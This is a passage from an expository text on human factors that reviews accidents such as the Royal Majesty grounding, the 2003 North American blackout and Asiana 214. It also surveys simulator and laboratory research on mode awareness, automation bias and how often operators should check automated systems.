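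The officers had also learned to depend on this alarm. Earlier in the ship's service, obstructions had sometimes interrupted the satellite signal for a few minutes, and the map on the radar screen would jump about and the alarm would usually sound. The officers could reasonably infer that any loss of signal would be obvious. The NTSB called their habit a *primary/backup inversion*, meaning that operators rely on the backup warning and stop looking at the primary indicator, which here was the letters on the receiver.

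Checking the satellite receiver against Loran-C would have exposed the error. The ship ended up 17 miles off its track after 33 and a half hours, an average drift of about half a mile an hour. Near Bermuda the navigator expected the two systems to agree to within a mile, so at a steady drift the gap would have looked suspicious within a few hours. The second officer testified that he did not use Loran-C to check the receiver because he considered Loran-C a backup in case the receiver failed. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on the day of the accident and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, since the ship would have been some 14 miles off track by then, and Loran-C showed the correct position after the grounding. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two.

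As the ship approached the coast, outside evidence began to contradict the console. The chief officer expected a buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. At about 18:45 his radar picked up an object at the time, bearing and distance he had predicted, and its position matched the buoy's on the electronic map. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the one he expected. The master asked him three times during the watch whether he had seen the buoy, and the chief officer finally answered that the ship had passed it. The master did not ask whether anyone had actually seen it, and the chief officer did not mention that he was relying only on a radar echo.

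The second officer took over at 20:00. About half an hour later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights on the port side. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the Boston lanes can't normally see. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He never found the next buoy, but told the master that he had, explaining later that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick it up. His false report deprived the master of a clue, but it was in a sense sincere, because he was so sure of the ship's position that he thought a missing buoy more likely meant a radar fault than a navigation error.

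Minutes before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered, and the master ran to the bridge. He switched on a second radar, set to a longer range, and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. The master had the receiver checked against Loran-C and only then learned that it had been wrong by at least 15 miles.

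The NTSB wrote that the officers had been "sailing the map display". It listed the probable cause as their overreliance on the automated features, poor training by the company, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the later signs. It also thought the officers might have stopped using two independent sources because the satellite receiver had worked well for more than three years. They could learn very little from that record about how the console would look with the antenna disconnected.

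### The North American blackout, 2003

Another alarm on the Royal Majesty had also been silent. The officers normally set the depth sounder's alarm to go off when there were three metres of water below the keel. Investigators found it set to zero, the setting used in harbours to keep it from ringing constantly. If it had been set to three metres, the second officer might have had as much as forty minutes' warning. Operators who hear no alarm usually assume that nothing is wrong, and in Ohio in August 2003 that assumption contributed to the largest blackout in North American history.

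FirstEnergy, a utility based in Akron, ran part of Ohio's high-voltage network. Its control room software compared measurements from lines and substations with set limits and raised an alarm when one went out of range. At 14:14 on 14 August, this software stopped without notifying the operators. Their screens stayed on, and the alarm list looked as it would have on a very quiet afternoon because no new alarms appeared.

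According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), FirstEnergy lost three of its major transmission lines between 15:05 and 15:57, and there were "many phone calls" during that time. The lines had touched trees. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines and would ordinarily have set off an alarm.

The operators' situation differed from the one at Three Mile Island because the rest of the control system generally went on collecting valid measurements after the alarm function failed. An operator who called up the right page and compared it with what he remembered could have discovered a missing line. But control rooms have alarms because nobody can watch hundreds of measurements at once. The operators had the false impression that all was well, and unless they suspected the alarms, they had no reason to look for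 the data that would have corrected it.

Warnings came by telephone. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly tripped and come back into service, but FirstEnergy's control room had no alarm or log entry for the event. The operator then has to choose between a caller, who may be mistaken about equipment at the far end of a line, and his own system, which has recorded nothing and has usually been right. Conversations with the regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent Transmission System Operator, did not settle the matter either. *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* (Shepard, 2003) reported three days after the blackout that, according to a spokeswoman for the coordinator, there were at least three such conversations while the problems were growing.

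FirstEnergy's technical staff knew more than the operators did. When the computers that hosted the alarm software failed, first the main one and then its backup, the system automatically paged the technical staff. They restarted the computers but did not check with the control room that alarms were coming through again, and the alarms were still not working. A report that a computer has restarted successfully is little evidence that the program operators depend on is working.

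The silence was itself a clue, since even an uneventful day produces routine alarms. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the industry body then responsible for reliability standards, called the operators "complicit" because they had not recognised the failure. No new alarm had reached them after 14:14, yet more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect it. The criticism is partly fair, but the operators were busy with other work, and it is hard to notice that alarms have stopped when no sound or flash marks the first missing one.

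The operators did not doubt their software until less than half an hour before the blackout. Shortly after 16:05 another major line in Ohio failed, and within minutes the disturbance spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people. Some places were without power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

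FirstEnergy quickly stated that it had failed to notice the line failures because its alarm system was not working. The company had an interest in this explanation, but the official inquiry supported its main point. In November 2003 the task force found that the failed alarm had left the operators unaware of the three lost lines and that they "took no action" that might have contained the failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The task force also faulted the regional coordinator for failing to detect the emerging problems.

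The alarm failure was only one part of what went wrong. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) summarised the causes in the final report as operator error, poor line maintenance and a shortage of reactive power, which a network needs to keep its voltage up. Working alarms would have given the operators time to act, although the trees would still have been untrimmed. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported the task force's conclusion that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. Because the software failed, it is unknown whether the operators would have cut off their own customers on a hot working afternoon, even with every alarm ringing.

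### What accident reports can and cannot establish

Accident investigations can establish, with more certainty than most other methods, that a false display misled competent people and how it did so. Investigators had physical records of much of what happened. The Royal Majesty carried an automatic logger that printed the course and speed from the satellite receiver. From the afternoon of 9 June until the ship reached Boston, the logged course alternated impossibly between 197 degrees and due north, so the NTSB could date the antenna's failure to within minutes. The receiver's manufacturer then tested the equipment and confirmed that it sent estimated positions to the autopilot when the cable was disconnected. One case documented this well is enough to refute the claim that trained officers would surely notice a false display.

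The evidence about what people believed is weaker. It consists mainly of testimony from people who had reason to defend themselves and who had since learned what happened. Frederick gave two accounts of why the block valve was closed. The chief officer's comparison with Loran-C does not fit the ship's position. The Royal Majesty's owner dismissed the second officer after the accident, and he left the country. Investigators therefore could not later ask him whether he had been listening to the radio when nearby fishermen tried to reach a cruise ship.

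Accident reports also can't show how often operators are misled in this way. Suppose a hundred ships a year lose their satellite signal on a long voyage, and on ninety-nine of them an officer notices the letters on the receiver. The other ship runs aground, and investigators write one report. If only two ships a year lose the signal and one runs aground, investigators also write one report, and it might read exactly the same, even though officers missed the letters 50% of the time instead of 1%. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to count the voyages on which the signal failed without causing an accident, and investigators don't examine those. Davis-Besse is known because American nuclear plants had to report such events even when they ended well.

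*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it, distorts how people interpret the cases that do get investigated. In experiments since the 1970s, people who were told the outcome of an event rated it as more likely than did people who read the same description without the ending, even when asked to disregard what they knew. A pipe temperature of 285°F stands out to a reader who knows the valve was stuck, but the operators saw it among a hundred alarms, and the pipe had been hot for as long as they could remember.

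The wording of the reports shows the risk of hindsight. The NTSB wrote that the second officer's response to the sightings "should have been deliberate and straightforward" and listed what he should have done at each point. But the investigators set aside their knowledge of the outcome when they judged the fishermen's radio call. The call gave the ship's true position almost two hours before the grounding, and in hindsight it looks like a clear warning. The NTSB still found it reasonable that the second officer had not responded, because the call expressed no urgency, was mixed with conversation in Portuguese, and named a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was.

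One way to limit hindsight bias is to ask how each sign would have looked if nothing had been wrong. The chief officer's radar echo would have looked much the same if the ship had been on course, so it is hard to blame him for not being alarmed, though he might have waited to confirm it by eye. The red lights on Nantucket would not normally have been visible from the shipping lanes, so they were strong evidence at the time to anyone who asked where they came from. A critic does not need to know that the ship ran aground to fault the second officer for ignoring them. At Three Mile Island, the operators would have seen a hot drain pipe at 4:05 even with the valve closed, but the pipe was still as hot at 5:30, when a closed valve would have let it cool.

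Even this test relies on the investigator's judgement of what a normal night looks like, and she will have studied one abnormal night in far more detail than any normal one. A more reliable comparison would observe crews using the same display when nobody, including the crews, knows the outcome in advance.

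## Cockpit studies: pilots and the modes of their autopilots

Flight simulators make that kind of comparison possible. Researchers can present the same unexpected event to twenty pilots in turn and record what each one looks at and does. Much of this work concerns autopilot modes, which are well suited to studying unread displays because an airliner shows its pilots which mode is engaged and the display is nearly always right.

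### Two places to look for a mode

Pilots give an autopilot short-term instructions through a mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons below the windscreen. A pilot turns a knob to set a target, such as an altitude of 10,000 feet, and presses a button for the mode that will take the aircraft there. For longer plans, he types a route with speeds and altitudes into a separate keyboard unit, then presses a button on the panel to make the autopilot follow it. VNAV, short for vertical navigation, is the mode that follows the planned climbs and descents.

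The *mode annunciator*, a strip of short labels such as "VNAV PTH" or "HOLD" on each pilot's main flight display, shows which mode is engaged. The targets on the panel are commanded states. The annunciator, however, gets its labels from the flight computers that hold the modes, so it shows the mode's confirmed state. This doesn't prove that the aircraft is doing what the mode requires.

The engaged mode can differ from the one a pilot last selected even when nothing is broken, as in the simulator case that Palmer described. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe another kind of automatic change, one that protects the aircraft from an unsafe condition. For example, if a pilot of a Boeing 737-300 asks for too steep a climb, the speed leaves its permitted range and the autopilot switches from "vertical speed" to "level change", which can alter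 the rate of climb dramatically.

To see the new mode, the pilot has to look away from the panel where she made her selection. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk on Boeing's research, Mumaw (2000) named this separation as a possible cause of inadequate monitoring. He also mentioned mode changes that happen without pilot input and the lack of clear guidance on how to monitor a computerised cockpit.

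### Surprises in ordinary flying

Sarter and Woods began by sending a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, asking what had surprised them about the automation. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds agreed that it still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Inexperience accounted for some of this. Among the 104 pilots who had never flown another computerised cockpit, 54% said there were modes or features they didn't understand, compared with 11% of the 19 who had.

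In 38 reports, pilots could not follow how VNAV calculated a climb or descent, or it did not start descending when they expected. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control kept them at 29,000 and they did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level past the point where it should have begun descending, although the autopilot and VNAV were both engaged. By the time the crew worked out why, the speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then commanded a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to catch up, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

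The crew correctly believed that VNAV was engaged. This surprise came from an old number stored on another page of the computer, so reading the annunciator would not have explained it. In some cases that look like inattention to modes, the pilot therefore knows the mode but not the data it is using.

These replies can't show how common surprises are, because pilots who had experienced one were probably more likely to return the form. Pilots also can't report a misunderstanding they never discovered. Sarter and Woods therefore watched ten crews training for the 737-300, saw the same kinds of difficulty, and then designed an experiment around those difficulties.

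### Twenty pilots on a simulated flight

Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown computerised cockpits in regular service for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were about to finish their training on them. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control. An observer recorded what the pilots did, and the pilots answered questions about the automation during quiet moments.

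Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse when a question or event required them to know what the automation would do next.

| Task or question | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 gave the full procedure at once |
| Predict the annunciator's labels during the takeoff run | 5 named both of the main labels |
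| Say when the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| Leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three methods, 7 knew none |

The abandoned takeoff shows why such knowledge matters. The *autothrottle* moves the engine throttles automatically. Below 64 knots on this aircraft, it pushes them forward again if the pilot just pulls them back, so he must disconnect it first. Sixteen pilots did not, and only three of them realised their mistake when asked about it directly. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting the autothrottle was standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he skipped that step.

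In another test, the experimenters removed the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its pointer and the guidance bars disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that a missing symbol may be a poor way to signal a fault. The control room operators in Ohio had the same difficulty with alarms that stopped arriving.

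Pilots also sometimes entered a new target, forgot to engage a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots forgot at least once, with 11 omissions in all. Sarter and Woods compare this to talking to a colleague, who would understand a new target as a request to go there. The pilots assumed that the aircraft was carrying out their instruction, but a glance at the annunciator would have shown that the mode had not changed.

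### From mode error to mode awareness

Researchers already had the term *mode error* for an action that is right in one mode but performed in another. The term came from simple devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user acts. Pilots can make the same error. On one airliner, they used a single window to set either a rate or an angle of descent, depending on the display mode. In that window, a rate of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees.

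An autopilot can change mode and fly for a long time without new instructions, so a crew can also go wrong by failing to step in. Sarter and Woods proposed the wider idea of *mode awareness*, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Weak feedback lets gaps in pilots' knowledge persist, because pilots who see little of what the automation is doing have few chances to correct their mistaken ideas. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Pilots can also spend years avoiding the modes they don't understand.

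The problem persisted in newer aircraft. Two papers titled *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* covered the Airbus A320, then among the most automated airliners. Woods and Sarter (1997) studied pilots' experiences of automation surprises, and Sarter and Woods (2000) studied pilots flying full simulated missions. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and there seemed to be more situations in which a pilot could intervene too late or not at all. Sarter and Woods thought this was probably because the A320's systems acted more independently and affected one another more.

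### What pilots look at

None of these experiments recorded where the pilots were looking. A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the label, or may have looked without understanding what it meant. In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tried to distinguish these possibilities with an eye tracker.

Mumaw's talk describes the plan. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. All of them flew only the Boeing 747-400. An experimenter played the other pilot. At several points the researchers made the annunciator show an artificial label. The test therefore covered wrong displays as well as unread ones, and a pilot who believed every label would fail part of it.

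The pilots spent far more effort monitoring basic information such as speed and altitude than monitoring the modes. They often did not check the annunciator after selecting a mode, and they often missed changes that the autopilot made by itself. In an eye-tracking study, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) also found that crews relied little on the annunciator. The crews kept track of the autopilot in various other ways, and paid very little attention to the annunciator when they weren't expecting a change.

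However, pilots who looked at the right label did not always act on it. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, return to one event from the 747 study. During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode labelled VNAV ALT, in which it would not start its descent at the planned point. Pilots needed to change the mode to VNAV PTH. Four of the 20 made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing about it. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend said they were surprised.

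So more than half of the pilots who failed had looked at a display that showed the information they needed. They may not have taken in the last three letters, or may have read them without knowing what they implied. Eye tracking can't distinguish these cases because it records only where the eyes point, so the researchers also tested the pilots on how each VNAV mode behaves. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the best evidence of awareness may be an appropriate action, because a pilot who corrects the mode has probably noticed and understood it.

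These results suggest why pilots don't read a correct annunciator. Speed and altitude keep changing and directly affect whether the aircraft is safe. A mode label may stay the same for a long time, and the pilot has just asked for most of its changes. Pilots can reasonably check it mainly when a change is due, but only if they know when changes can occur. A pilot who doesn't know that a steep climb can change the mode has no reason to check for it. Mumaw called such monitoring "knowledge-driven", so telling pilots to look more often would have helped few of the nine who had already looked.

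### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the sea wall in front of a runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The aircraft had been too high on its approach. The pilot at the controls selected a mode called flight level change, but the altitude on the panel was set to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it started to climb. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle.

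This combination put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, which leaves the throttles where they are and does not control the speed. The annunciator showed the change, but the NTSB found that none of the three pilots in the cockpit had noticed it. The crew had selected a speed of 137 knots, and the pilot at the controls expected the autothrottle to maintain it. Instead, the aircraft slowed to little more than 100 knots, and the crew tried to climb away too late.

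The selected speed was a commanded state, and the pilot's own action had ended the automatic control that was supposed to maintain it. The label "HOLD" was accurate but not very informative, and it could easily suggest that the autothrottle was holding the selected speed. Mumaw and Billman use this mode as an example of why trainers need to test what pilots know as well as where they look.

The operators at Three Mile Island had no direct indication of the valve's position, but this crew had an accurate mode label and a working airspeed display. Even someone who misunderstood HOLD could have seen the danger from the airspeed. The pilot's mistaken belief about the mode therefore explains why he did not move the throttles himself, but not why three people failed to react to the falling speed in time. The NTSB also criticised how the crew managed the descent and monitored the airspeed.

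### Whether "loss of awareness" explains anything

Accident analysts commonly describe cases like Asiana 214 as a "loss of awareness". Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) object that such terms, including "complacency", rename what happened without explaining it. Suppose an analyst says a crew missed a falling airspeed because they had lost awareness of it. If the only evidence for the lost awareness is that they missed it, the explanation is circular. No finding could contradict it, because every crew that misses something has by definition lost awareness of it.

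Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that these concepts are supported by many experiments and yield falsifiable predictions. Researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, for example by freezing a simulator, blanking the screens and asking the pilot what the aircraft is doing. A pilot might know the answer and still choose the wrong action, or not know it and act correctly by luck. Researchers can also measure complacency by how often people check a system, without waiting for an accident.

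Sarter and Woods point out that asking a pilot about the mode can skew the measurement, because he learns from the question that the mode matters and may then retrieve knowledge he would not have used in flight. They also call "situation awareness", the broader term for knowing what is going on around one, "just a label" for several mental activities that researchers should study separately. Woods and Sarter similarly object to the term "human error", which they think leads people to look for a fault in either the pilot or the machine when the trouble lies in how the two work together.

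The VNAV event suggests how to settle much of this dispute. "Loss of mode awareness" describes all 16 pilots who failed to correct the mode in time, but does not by itself explain why they failed. The gaze records separate the nine who looked from the seven who did not, and a test of knowledge can narrow the cause further. A clearer signal might help a pilot who did not look, while one who looked without understanding needs a plainer label or better training. Dekker and Hollnagel are therefore right to object when accident investigators infer a mental state from the outcome alone. Their objection is much weaker against an experiment that measures what pilots saw and knew as well as what they did.

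How people explain an automation surprise also affects which remedies they try. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a field survey in aviation, compared judging an individual pilot's thinking against a norm with treating a surprise as part of how people make sense of a situation together with their equipment. The first approach tends to lead people to correct the pilot, while the second draws more attention to what the crew could have inferred from the cockpit at the time.

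### How far the simulator findings carry

The simulator studies show that experienced pilots can overlook or misunderstand an accurate mode display. They are much less informative about how often this happens. In the 747 study, four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. If those 20 were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The researchers also fitted several events into an hour that might normally contain none.

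Some features of the simulator experiments probably make pilots look worse than they are. In both the 737 and 747 experiments, someone working for the researchers sat in the second seat, and a real colleague might have caught some of the errors. But volunteers in an experiment know they are being watched and may expect trouble, which should make them more alert than on a routine flight. Failures caused by missing knowledge are the most likely to carry over to real flights, because a pilot who doesn't understand a mode in the simulator won't understand it in the air either.

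Later work has tried to make the annunciator's information harder to miss. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) reports a test in which a green border appeared around the flight information affected by a mode change. Pilots looked more often, which the paper interprets as a sign of better awareness. But looking more often may not mean that pilots notice errors, since nine pilots in the 747 study looked at the wrong mode and left it as it was. A stronger test would check whether pilots with the green border correct a wrong mode more often.

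Mode confusion also occurs outside the simulator. According to Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, an undated news summary, Joris Field surveyed 145 airline pilots, who reported an average of two mode confusions a year. VNAV was again the largest source. For a pilot who makes 300 flights a year, that would be one confusion every 150 flights. Accidents are much rarer, which implies that crews nearly always recover. But pilots can report only the confusions they eventually noticed, so the true number is probably higher.

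## Laboratory experiments: when people stop checking

In a laboratory, the experimenter plants every failure, so she knows how many each participant missed. She can also make sure that correct information is on the screen or one click away. In some experiments, a computer recorded whether the participant opened it.

### Steady automation and missed failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by keeping a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges and dealt with malfunctions. When the routine failed to detect a malfunction, the participant was supposed to notice and step in.

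For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine noticed only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the alternating routine noticed about four-fifths. The gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes.

Participants who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very well, whether the routine was steady or not. The gauges were readable, then, and people missed failures because other work competed for their attention. Some of the people with a steady routine had one that missed nearly half the malfunctions, so a strong belief in the automation can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people settle early on how to divide their attention, and a steady routine gives them little reason to reconsider.

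### Worse than having no aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether an aid that sometimes fails does harm itself, apart from the demands of other tasks, by including a group with no aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, and half had a computer that monitored the flight and recommended actions. Both groups had instruments that were always right.

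The computer sometimes failed to announce an event that the instruments showed. Missing such an event was an *error of omission*. Students with the computer responded to 59% of these events, and students without it to 97%. At other times the computer recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and following the recommendation was an *error of commission*. Students made this error about 65% of the time, even though they had been told in training to trust the instruments.

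An omission error resembles what happened in the Ohio control room when the alarms went silent. In a commission error, the person acts on a false display even though evidence against it is available. She might never have looked at that evidence, or she might have looked and believed the computer instead. Skitka and colleagues' error rates cannot separate these two cases.

### Counting the checks

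Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin used a task that recorded every check participants made. Participants supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which normally regulates oxygen, pressure and temperature automatically. When a fault occurs, a warning comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. Participants can accept the diagnosis and send a repair order at once, or first compare it with the raw readings of tank levels and flows.

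Each of these readings stays hidden until she clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds, so the log shows which ones she opened before deciding. Two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses, but for the most complex faults she also has to adjust part of the system and see how it responds. While doing this, she must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears about twice a minute.

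In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave this task to 56 engineering students, 42 with the aid and 14 without. All had trained for several hours and passed a test on the faults. The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

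The students showed no obvious carelessness before the aid failed. On average, they opened 93.5% of the readings they needed, and this share did not fall over two hours. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, which was a sensible way to save effort. They were slightly less thorough on harder checks, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system.

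Even so, 18 of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students working without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The students may still have been better off with the aid. When it was right, they diagnosed almost every fault correctly, while students working alone diagnosed about 91% correctly. If people accept 43% of wrong diagnoses, a rough calculation suggests that the aided group would do better overall as long as the aid is wrong less than about one time in five. The aid's errors would matter more if they involved the most dangerous faults.

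Results vary too much between experiments for the 43% to be a stable measure of how people behave. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in one of their group's two 2008 experiments with this kind of task, and 75% did in the other. In both, most of those who accepted it had not checked it fully, which suggested that getting people to check would be enough to solve the problem.

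### Looking without taking in

The log from 2012 showed that this explanation was too simple. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The readings contradicted the diagnosis unambiguously, and the unaided students' success shows that people with this training could interpret them.

Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't match, while those who missed it went through them at the same speed as on the 18 earlier occasions, when everything had matched. They would probably have taken longer if they had noticed the conflict and weighed it before siding with the aid.

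In a second experiment, with 88 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students who faced a wrong diagnosis from the aid | 42 | 88 |
| Accepted it | 18 | 11 |
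| Accepted it after an incomplete check | 7 | 6 |
| Accepted it after opening every necessary reading | 11 | 5 |

Of the five in the bottom right-hand cell, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

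Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The students kept doing the check they had learned, but no longer paid enough attention to notice an unexpected value. The questionnaire results could also have another explanation. A student might have read the low flow correctly, forgotten it a moment later, and filled the gap in her memory with whatever fit the diagnosis she had just accepted. The unchanged reading times favour inattention, but they come from the first experiment, and the recall evidence comes from four people.

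The nine pilots who looked at the wrong autopilot mode and did not change it may have had a similar lapse, although some may not have known what the label implied. A lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the Berlin students, given their test scores.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey had already proposed an account that could cover such a lapse. A busy person may look away to another task, or may keep looking at a display while thinking about something else. Either way, she usually suffers no harm, because the automation is usually right. Each time nothing goes wrong, checking less feels safer the next time, until a failure interrupts the cycle. The account explains why complacency and automation bias so often occur together, because a person who never opens a reading and one who looks at it without taking it in both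 have only the automated cue to go on.

It does not cover the student who knew about the contradiction and still followed the aid. He had the information but misjudged it. He was the only such case among the 11 who erred in the second experiment, but such cases might be more common in a task where the raw readings are ambiguous.

### Trust that fits the machine

John Lee and Katrina See (2004) treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an automated system will help her reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Trust influences whether a person relies on the system, but so do other things, such as her workload. People may therefore check too little even if they trust the machine less, although the word "overtrust" suggests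 otherwise.

Lee and See add two requirements. One is *resolution*, how closely differences in trust follow differences in the system's abilities. A person with poor resolution trusts a good system and a mediocre one about equally. The other is *specificity*, which means that a person's trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole.

Specificity matters most for an unverified display. If a valve sticks in 5% of closings, an operator who believes its command-driven light 95% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust on average, but she still can't tell which closings failed. She would do better to trust the light completely as evidence of what she commanded and not at all as evidence of the valve's position.

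The Berlin students' ratings also show that trust can rise without checking falling. In the second experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis right at the start. In the group that then worked on for two hours, trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned, so trust ratings alone would have been a poor guide to how much they checked.

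### How much checking is enough

All these experiments compare people who checked or detected less with people who checked or detected more. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) objected that this doesn't establish complacency. A supervisor with several tasks has to look away from each of them some of the time, and checking a reliable system less often may be right. A critic must work out how often she should have checked before calling her complacent.

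Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes a complaint that using the word "complacency" is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) repeats an older definition that refers to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". "Unjustified" raises the same problem, because applying it requires a standard for when the assumption is justified.

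An invented example shows how to find such a standard. Suppose an aid gives one wrong diagnosis in 200, acting on a wrong diagnosis costs £1,000, and a check costs £2 of an operator's time. Over 200 diagnoses, checking every one costs £400 and prevents a loss of £1,000, so she should always check. Now suppose the aid is wrong only once in 1,000 diagnoses. Checking them all costs £2,000 and still prevents a loss of only £1,000, so she should accept the diagnoses without looking. Checking is worthwhile when:

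chance of an error × cost of a miss > cost of a check

With these figures, checking breaks even when the aid is wrong once in 500 diagnoses. This assumes that a check always reveals the error. If she looks but misses the error half the time, each check is worth half as much, and the break-even point rises to one error in 250.

A valve that may open at any time poses a slightly different problem, because the operator must decide how often to check it. Suppose it opens once in 1,000 hours on average, each hour it stays open unnoticed costs £1,000, and each check costs £2. If she checks at regular intervals, she will discover the open valve half an interval late on average.

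| Time between checks | Cost of checking, per hour | Expected loss from an open valve, per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | £2.00 | £0.50 | £2.50 |
| 2 hours | £1.00 | £1.00 | £2.00 |
| 4 hours | £0.50 | £2.00 | £2.50 |

The best interval between checks is √(2 × cost of a check ÷ (failures per hour × cost per hour of an unnoticed failure)), which is two hours here. Moray and Inagaki call checking at this rate *eutactic*. By this standard, an operator who checks every four hours is complacent, and one who checks every hour is too sceptical. If the valve were ten times as reliable, the best interval would be a little over six hours.

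Even the eutactic operator will miss some failures. If the valve opens for ten minutes, she has only a one in twelve chance of looking while it is open. A missed failure is therefore poor evidence that an operator was checking too little.

The objection applies most strongly to the 1993 experiment, because Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people detected, not how often they looked at the gauges. The people with the changing routine showed that better detection was possible, but they might have been checking too much. Some later work has the same problem. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 non-pilots on a similar flight simulation, define complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. By that definition, every missed malfunction counts as complacency, including those that an ideal supervisor would have missed.

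*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated an optimal monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task. Applied to earlier data, the model assigned a higher cost to the monitoring of people with steady, highly reliable automation, so their strategy was worse than it could have been. But it became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Unlike in the valve example, the best strategy in this model was the same at every level of reliability, so how a participant is judged may depend on how the analyst sets up the costs.

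The Berlin experiments partly address the objection. Manzey and colleagues counted checks directly and compared them with a list of the readings each diagnosis required. But a check that was complete by this standard was not necessarily worth doing. Every student received €70 for completing the study, so missing an error led to nothing worse than hurt pride and some extra work. The objection also has less force for the students who opened all the readings, because they had already done the work of checking without benefiting from it.

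### Warnings, practice and experience of failure

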